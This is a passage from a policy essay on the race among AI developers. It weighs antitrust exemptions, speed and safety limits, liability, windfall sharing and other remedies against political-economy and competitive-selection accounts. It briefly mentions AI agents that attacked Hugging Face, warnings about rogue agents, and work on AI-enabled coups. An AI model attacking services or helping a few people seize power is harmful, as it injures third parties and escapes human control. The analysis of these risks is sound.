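These cases suggest that the leading developers were less trapped than they sometimes claimed, at least for delays of weeks or a few months. They provide little evidence about a delay of a year. They also come from the two companies that, in Alberto's view, dominated the frontier, and a leader has more room to delay than a developer in fifth place. The commercial damage from a delay may also take time to appear. If customers who left for Google in late 2026 stay there, Anthropic and OpenAI will have less room to delay the next time they are worried about a model.

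### Does talk of a race create one?

Companies and governments may also be trapped in a race they helped start by talking about it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They thought describing AI as a race was dangerous even if nobody was racing yet, because people who believe they are in a race will take shortcuts on safety and see cooperation as weakness. They recommended presenting AI as a project from which all countries could benefit.

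A small change to the testing table shows how this could work. The numbers below are A's payoffs, and B's are the same.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that B will race, A expects 3(1 − p) from pacing and 2(1 − p) + p from racing, so racing is better only when p is above 50%. If speeches about an unstoppable rival raise A's estimate of p from 40% to 60%, A will race. B will see this and race as well, so the speeches will seem to have been right. With the original payoffs, where cutting corners against a careful rival earned 4, A would race whatever anyone said, so speeches matter only if each firm would rather pace when the other does.

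In the well-known case of the missile gap, American politicians warned in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only about 10 to 25. The United States built about a thousand anyway, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had built a similar number.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little good evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and that American claims to the contrary could provoke such a race. These claims are also useful to companies that want to avoid regulation, as OpenAI's request of March 2025 shows. They help a company argue for lighter rules even if its managers sincerely believe in the Chinese threat.

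The argument is much weaker for rivalry between American companies. After ChatGPT attracted millions of users, Google hurried to release a chatbot without needing any talk of a race to prompt it. Even between countries, talk is only part of the cause, because China had planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI. Governments that talk about winning can also cooperate to some extent. In September 2026, the White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

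Amodei's position includes both pacing AI development and competing with rivals. He rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called his first essay an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Western critics of the industry say something similar about Anthropic.

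Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose that each new generation of American models takes six months of work, that the law then stops all progress for two and a half months, and that Chinese developers complete a generation every six months. A six-month lead would last about 20 months and a twelve-month lead about 41. This calculation exaggerates how fast the lead would shrink, because other work would continue during the wait and Chinese developers learn partly from American models. So competition with China may limit how long the United States can go on slowing down alone, but it doesn't prevent the United States from starting to slow down.

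Legislators could test companies that cite China as a reason to oppose a speed limit. They could add a clause that suspends the limit if independent evaluators find a Chinese model within, say, three months of the best American one. A company whose only worry was China should then accept the law, and one that still opposed it would have to give another reason.

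## Which remedies follow from each account

The political-economy account often leads to breaking up large AI companies, and the competitive-selection account to letting them agree to slow down. Each remedy risks making the other account's problem worse. If a court split OpenAI in two, the AI race would have one more developer, and in Gan's model an extra developer makes all the others hurry more. If the government let OpenAI and Anthropic agree to slow down, two of the leading sellers of AI would decide together how good their products should be.

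An agreement to slow down is hard to judge because the firms can profit whether or not it makes anyone safer. Suppose three developers delay their next models by six months. They save 6 billion dollars on training and earn another 3 billion because customers have nothing newer to buy. The delay also prevents 20 billion dollars of expected damage to other people if the developers spend the time on testing, and none if they don't. Apart from the cost of the tests, they gain 9 billion dollars either way, so a regulator can't tell from their enthusiasm whether the agreement will prevent harm.

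### What rivals may agree on

Section 1 of the American Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade, which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts judge these agreements in two ways. Some, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal per se, so a court won't ask whether they did any good. For others, courts apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output, and a safety argument would then probably not save it.

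Safety might not count for much under the rule of reason either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, an argument close to the competitive-selection account. The Court replied that the Sherman Act rests on the belief that competition is good, and that the members of a trade can't exempt themselves by deciding that competition is dangerous. Congress can make exemptions for that reason, and it often has.

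Lawyers disagree about how this applies to AI. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the developers hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have announced joint safety procedures and treated delayed releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output and are lawful.

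According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, rival firms can usually share incident reports, weaknesses in their models and ways to defend those models. They run a greater antitrust risk if they discuss release dates, training budgets or the pace of development.

European law is somewhat more open to safety arguments. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but it allows those that improve products or technology if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction goes no further than necessary, and real competition remains. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission let washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models. But it later fined carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic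 puts the fines at about a billion dollars.

An agreement to pace AI would partly resemble both the washing machine makers' giving up a wasteful product and the carmakers' holding back a cleaner one, because it would delay a more useful model to avoid a danger. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks that carefully structured talks about common safety standards may be lawful in Europe if they don't keep other companies from entering the market or growing.

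### Asking for an exemption

*AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, was written before competition to build advanced AI had become intense. It examined the forms of cooperation that safety researchers had proposed, mostly under European law, and suggested how firms could reduce the legal risk. One such proposal was OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This carried legal risk because, if the rival accepted, the two firms would have agreed not to compete.

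Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more limited arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and tell other developers, who would pause similar work until it was safe to resume. They said antitrust law could be an obstacle.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the American government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). OpenAI's Sam Altman disagreed, writing that the companies could start without an exemption (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). But Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated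 slowdown.

An exemption gives firms more protection than guidance does. Congress can exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act, and courts must respect the exemption. An agency can only say how it intends to use its own powers. In a business review letter, for instance, the Justice Department tells a firm whether it would challenge a particular plan. Courts may find the agency's view persuasive, but customers can still sue and, if they win, collect three times their losses.

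On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a class action against the companies that sell these services. They claim that Amodei's essay and his rivals' approving replies on the same day formed an illegal agreement, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They still have to show that a few public statements amount to an agreement. If they succeed, the law will allow companies to slow down only on their own, and on the competitive-selection account, a firm that does so puts itself at a disadvantage.

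Several proposals fall between a full exemption and no exemption. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral, mentions two. A legal analysis calls for safe harbours, which would protect defined kinds of safety cooperation by statute, and a think tank wants to protect joint research by firms with up to 25% of a market. OpenAI alone had a larger share of the generative AI market in 2023, so the second proposal would do little for the leading developers.

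Safety cooperation can also bring commercial advantages. Anthropic formed Project Glasswing to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure and gave the group's members exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep out competitors. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because the developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, but a lobby for the largest AI companies would hardly have wanted this result.

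### What the authorities have done

American officials from both parties have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, whom Donald Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced competition law under Joe Biden, thought existing law was enough. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

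The Justice Department has been a little more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said on 17 September that it might update a 2014 statement that allows companies to share information about cyberattacks. He also offered to meet any developer with a concern, although none had asked by then, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. An updated statement could make it easier to share warnings about rogue agents, but nothing in the 2014 version would allow rivals to agree on speed.

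The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In April 2026 *Bloomberg* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were nonetheless working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division at the time, when asked about this, said only that he was monitoring such cooperation. Critics of the industry may notice that the companies cooperated to protect their property before agreeing on any measures to protect the public.

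The FTC also opened its own investigation in the summer of 2026, which ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says covers unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. It does not concern monopoly or the proposed slowdown. In October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) contrasts the investigation with the agency's 2024 inquiry into the developers' partnerships with cloud companies, which did concern competition. The new investigation could lead to penalties for a company that misled its customers about safety, but not to a break-up.

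### More developers or fewer?

Breaking up a company weakens its control over what others need, but judges have been reluctant to order it. On 2 September 2026 a federal judge declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange, although she had found that it held an illegal monopoly. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) says she told Google to change its conduct instead, for instance by letting publishers take their data elsewhere.

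Authorities have been more willing to open a market than to break up a company. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp while the Commission finished an investigation. Meta complained in The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) that OpenAI and other huge companies would get a paid product for free. The concern is fair, since opening one large company's product may help another. But a small company can sell an assistant without training a frontier model, so the order gives users more choice without adding a competitor in frontier models.

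A 2025 American ruling could do more to speed up the AI race, because it requires Google to share search data with qualified rivals, including AI companies. In *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Keynote*, a speech about winning that race through competition, Slater praised the ruling and considered faster innovation a benefit. Someone who blames competitive selection for AI harm would also expect the ruling to speed up innovation, but would worry about it for that reason.

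A government could avoid this problem by making Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell their shares in AI developers. This would weaken the cloud companies' influence without creating another developer. It might still make the race worse if it left developers with less money, and therefore less slack. It might also do so if investors had been restraining rivalry between companies they partly owned.

Safety researchers give several reasons for wanting fewer developers, or at least developers that act together. A leader without close rivals can use its lead for testing, developers that cooperate can share what they learn about dangerous models, and a government can inspect two laboratories more easily than twenty. Having more developers also raises the chance that one of them will misjudge a dangerous model, even if none of them is in a hurry. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of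 wrongly deciding that such a model is safe and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023) that a single international laboratory should develop the most advanced AI, with a ban on such work elsewhere. This would end the race if every powerful country accepted it, but whoever ran the laboratory would have enormous power. Some safety researchers worry about that as much as the industry's critics do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people controlling the most capable systems could use them to seize a country.

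### Limits on speed and safety

A legislature can make a dangerous shortcut less profitable by banning it for everyone. It can set a safety limit, which requires a model to pass tests, or a speed limit, which requires developers to wait between models or use less computing for research. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan uses for his numbers, imagines a safety limit in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In that scenario, the cap lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though both figures are only the forecasters' judgement.

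Both accounts imply that such limits will reduce harm if they bind all serious rivals and the industry doesn't write them. Small developers will probably struggle with the cost of compliance.

The nearest real example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. In Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*, a Commission spokesman said the EU had sent its first requests for information and that companies must prove their services are safe. But Huijts notes that the Act generally doesn't cover models that a company is still testing or uses only for research, so it may not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

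### Making developers pay for damage

Liability addresses the externality directly, since a firm that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. It should also slow the growth of careless companies, a remedy that follows from the competitive-selection account. Critics of the industry would welcome compensation for victims, but they would point out that many of the harms they describe are legal. For example, a court can't award damages to a data labeller merely because the pay was low.

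Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth 1 trillion dollars takes a 1% risk of causing 30 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 300 billion dollars, but the company can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most 10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer charges for the risk in advance. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has also proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

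Courts can apply existing law without waiting for Congress. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 for allegedly violating consumer protection laws. A White House task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). New laws could strengthen or weaken liability. AI companies could ask for the same bargain Congress gave nuclear operators in 1957, when it required them to carry insurance but capped their liability because few companies would otherwise have built reactors.

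### Publicly owned or funded AI

A public developer has no shareholders who demand a return, and it can publish its methods and data. Governments can pay for one, as Switzerland did with Apertus, or let researchers use public computers so they don't have to ask a company for access. In 2024 the United States began a trial of the second approach, the National AI Research Resource. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donated part of what it offers, so researchers who use it still depend partly on the industry.

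Whether public AI slows the race depends on its purpose. If a government builds a model for hospitals and schools, the project raises few concerns under the competitive-selection account. If the government wants the best model in the world, it joins the race and may have more money than the other competitors. Under the political-economy account, public AI is a remedy only if the public controls it. A secret military laboratory would remove private owners without giving workers or citizens any say.

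### Bargaining by workers and data producers

Collective bargaining across a whole industry, as in the Hollywood writers' contract, addresses both causes because it takes some power from owners and holds competing companies to the same rules. It does less for people outside the industry, since a union may accept a dangerous product in return for secure jobs.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, scientists, artists and others whose work goes into AI form coalitions to negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting. They argue that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero and the gains go to companies with the means to collect and process it. If this continues, people will have less reason to produce new information,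 and wealth could end up with very few owners.

Producers would gain from acting together. For example, an AI company might earn 100 if it can train on the archives of ten newspapers, 99 if one refuses, and 40 if all refuse. The company loses only 1 if a single newspaper refuses, so the ten can get at most 10 between them if they bargain separately. Together they can ask for up to 60.

Vincent and colleagues don't think regulation can replace bargaining, because AI companies have too much political influence and laws are hard to coordinate between countries. They also don't expect open models to be enough while the best models stay closed or people need capital to profit from the open ones. Their own proposal would put companies that pay for the archives at a disadvantage, as the competitive-selection account predicts, because a company that copies the archives without permission, perhaps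 in another country, has lower costs. The largest developers could also pay more easily than small ones.

Antitrust law is an obstacle here too. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers who had refused to represent poor defendants until the government paid them more. Employees who form a union are exempt, but self-employed people usually aren't. The FTC issued a statement in January 2025 interpreting that exemption, though according to Mondaq an agency can't create a new one. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to clarify or expand what coalitions of data producers may do.

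So critics who oppose an exemption for AI companies may want one for those companies' suppliers. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a newspaper has far less bargaining power than Google. But their argument then depends on who holds power, so they can't simply say that competitors should never cooperate.

Australia's 2021 law, which let news publishers bargain collectively with Google and Facebook, is probably the closest real example. Both companies made deals to pay for news. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Meta stopped showing news there. A coalition has little power over a company that can do without what the coalition sells, and AI companies may need human writing less as their models learn from problems whose answers a computer can check.

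### Sharing the prize

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed a different way to weaken the race. AI companies would promise, before anyone knew which of them would succeed, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. No company has ever earned that much in a year, so the promise costs little to make now.

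Who receives the money affects the race. In the table below, three firms compete for a prize of 100, and the winner gives away half.

| | Winner keeps | Each loser gets | Public gets | Gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Half goes to the public | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Half goes to the two rivals | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Sharing profits with rivals slows the race more than sharing them with the public, because each firm loses less by coming second. But the public gets nothing, and a critic of corporate power would see three companies dividing the profits among themselves. Sharing with the public suits both accounts better.

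A company can easily abandon a voluntary promise. The best-known real example is OpenAI's limit on investors' returns, which the company removed in 2025, when returns that high had begun to look plausible. A tax would be harder to escape. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and a legislature could set up a similar fund for AI. If only one country imposed such a tax, companies might move their profits elsewhere.

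### Open release

Open release weakens the owner's control over access to a model. Critics of the industry expect only some benefit, because users still need chips and customers. Under the competitive-selection account, open release has mixed effects. Complete and immediate publication nearly stops the race in Gan's model, but ordinary open release mostly gives more companies a good starting point, and nobody can withdraw a released model that turns out to be dangerous.

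Companies decide for themselves whether to publish a model, as DeepSeek did with R1. Governments could require publication of models that they pay for. A safer compromise might be to open models well behind the frontier and restrict more dangerous ones, but somebody would have to decide which models are dangerous, and developers of closed models would have a stake in that decision.

### AI Now's programme

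The AI Now Institute doesn't choose a single remedy from this list. It calls the dispute over AI "a fight about power, not progress" and proposes five ways to shift that power:

- Show how the AI industry works against the interests of ordinary people.
- Help workers organise, in order to protect the public and its institutions from what the institute calls AI-enabled capture.
- Adopt a "zero-trust" policy agenda for AI.
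- Connect people who work on research, policy and public argument.
- Pursue innovation that serves the public "without AI at the center".

Under the first heading, the institute suggests campaigns against cuts to government services made in the name of AI, against data centres, and against software that uses personal information to set people's prices and wages. It argues that warnings about extinction and technical bias are too remote from people's daily lives to build a movement around. The third heading goes back at least to 2023, when the institute and two other organisations published a "zero trust" framework under which governments would enforce existing laws, set clear prohibitions, and make companies prove that their systems are safe.

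That last demand resembles Amodei's proposed law, which would also make developers assess their models before using them. The institute goes further by questioning whether people should build the systems at all. It wants innovation with other aims, and a publicly owned copy of ChatGPT would not meet that goal.

Opposition to data centres could also slow the race, although the institute supports it for other reasons, such as water use, pollution and the cost of electricity. Local campaigns led to pauses in construction in the Netherlands and Chile, and an Indiana group has called for a moratorium. But a company that can't build in one town may build in the next, and towns that want tax revenue have a reason to accept it. A national limit on new computing power would prevent this, but it would still give an advantage to companies that already have data centres.

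### What each side has to answer

Supporters of an agreement among developers to slow down have to explain why the people who profit from AI should decide its pace. Developers would probably give more weight to dangers that threaten all of them, such as a disaster that turned the public against AI, than to low wages or surveillance. They might also time a pause to suit their investors. Even if the agreement were sincere, everyone else would have to trust the companies.

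Someone who supports breaking up the industry has to explain why smaller companies would be more careful. More choice may help customers, but it doesn't protect people from a model that somebody else bought. Ten developers would also be harder to inspect than three, and each could claim to have no money to spare for safety. A supporter might reply that smaller companies would have less power to resist regulation. This is plausible, but small companies have often lobbied effectively through trade associations.

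A common rule enforced by a public body can meet both objections. Developers don't have to negotiate with one another about speed, so the rule needs no cartel, and a developer that obeys it doesn't fall behind other developers bound by it. American law allows rivals to campaign together for such a rule, because courts have held since 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid joint lobbying. If the rule works, a government can also break up the largest companies with less fear of speeding up the race, since the new companies would face the same limit.

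The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows that such a rule can work even when a large firm benefits from it. DuPont, the largest producer of the gases that destroyed ozone, supported international limits partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that refused to join, which reduced the advantage of staying out. AI would be harder to control because a country can't measure the progress of software as easily as the production of a gas.

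Regulatory capture could defeat the rule and give supporters of both accounts reason to oppose it. Suppose the law makes developers wait 60 days before they use a new model to improve the next, and the largest developer persuades the regulator to exempt companies whose safety procedures resemble its own. It can then keep going while its rivals wait, which gives it power over them and gives them a stronger reason to break the rule in secret. Capture can also be less deliberate. American aviation regulators let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing knew the aircraft best, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

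A legislature can make regulatory capture harder, though probably not impossible. It can pay inspectors well enough that they don't need jobs in the industry, require the regulator to publish every exception it grants and the reasons for it, and let workers and other affected people challenge those exceptions in court. It can also fund independent researchers to repeat the companies' tests. Amodei's version of the law would leave much of this undecided, so a critic could support the principle and still oppose the bill.

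The table below compares the remedies on the assumption that someone enforces them competently.

| Remedy | What it weakens | Political-economy account | Competitive-selection account | Which account expects it to backfire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public limits on speed and safety | The gain from cutting safety | Helps if the industry doesn't write them | Helps if they bind all serious rivals | Neither |
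| Liability with compulsory insurance | The externality | Helps victims of unlawful harm | Slows the growth of careless firms | Neither |
| Industry-wide collective bargaining | Owners' power over workers and data | Helps | Helps if rivals can't avoid it | Neither |
| A windfall tax paid to the public | The size of the prize | Helps | Helps somewhat | Neither |
| Public AI for public services | Dependence on private owners | Helps if the public controls it | Makes little difference | Neither |
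| Breaking up large developers | Concentrated control | Helps | Adds racers with less slack | Competitive-selection |
| Open release of frontier models | Control over access | Helps somewhat | Adds racers and prevents recall | Competitive-selection |
| An antitrust exemption for a private slowdown | Rivalry | Permits a cartel | Helps | Political-economy |
| Sharing the windfall among rivals | The gain from winning | Divides the profits among a few owners | Helps | Political-economy |
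| A single frontier laboratory | Rivalry | Concentrates power further | Helps if no rival stays outside | Political-economy |
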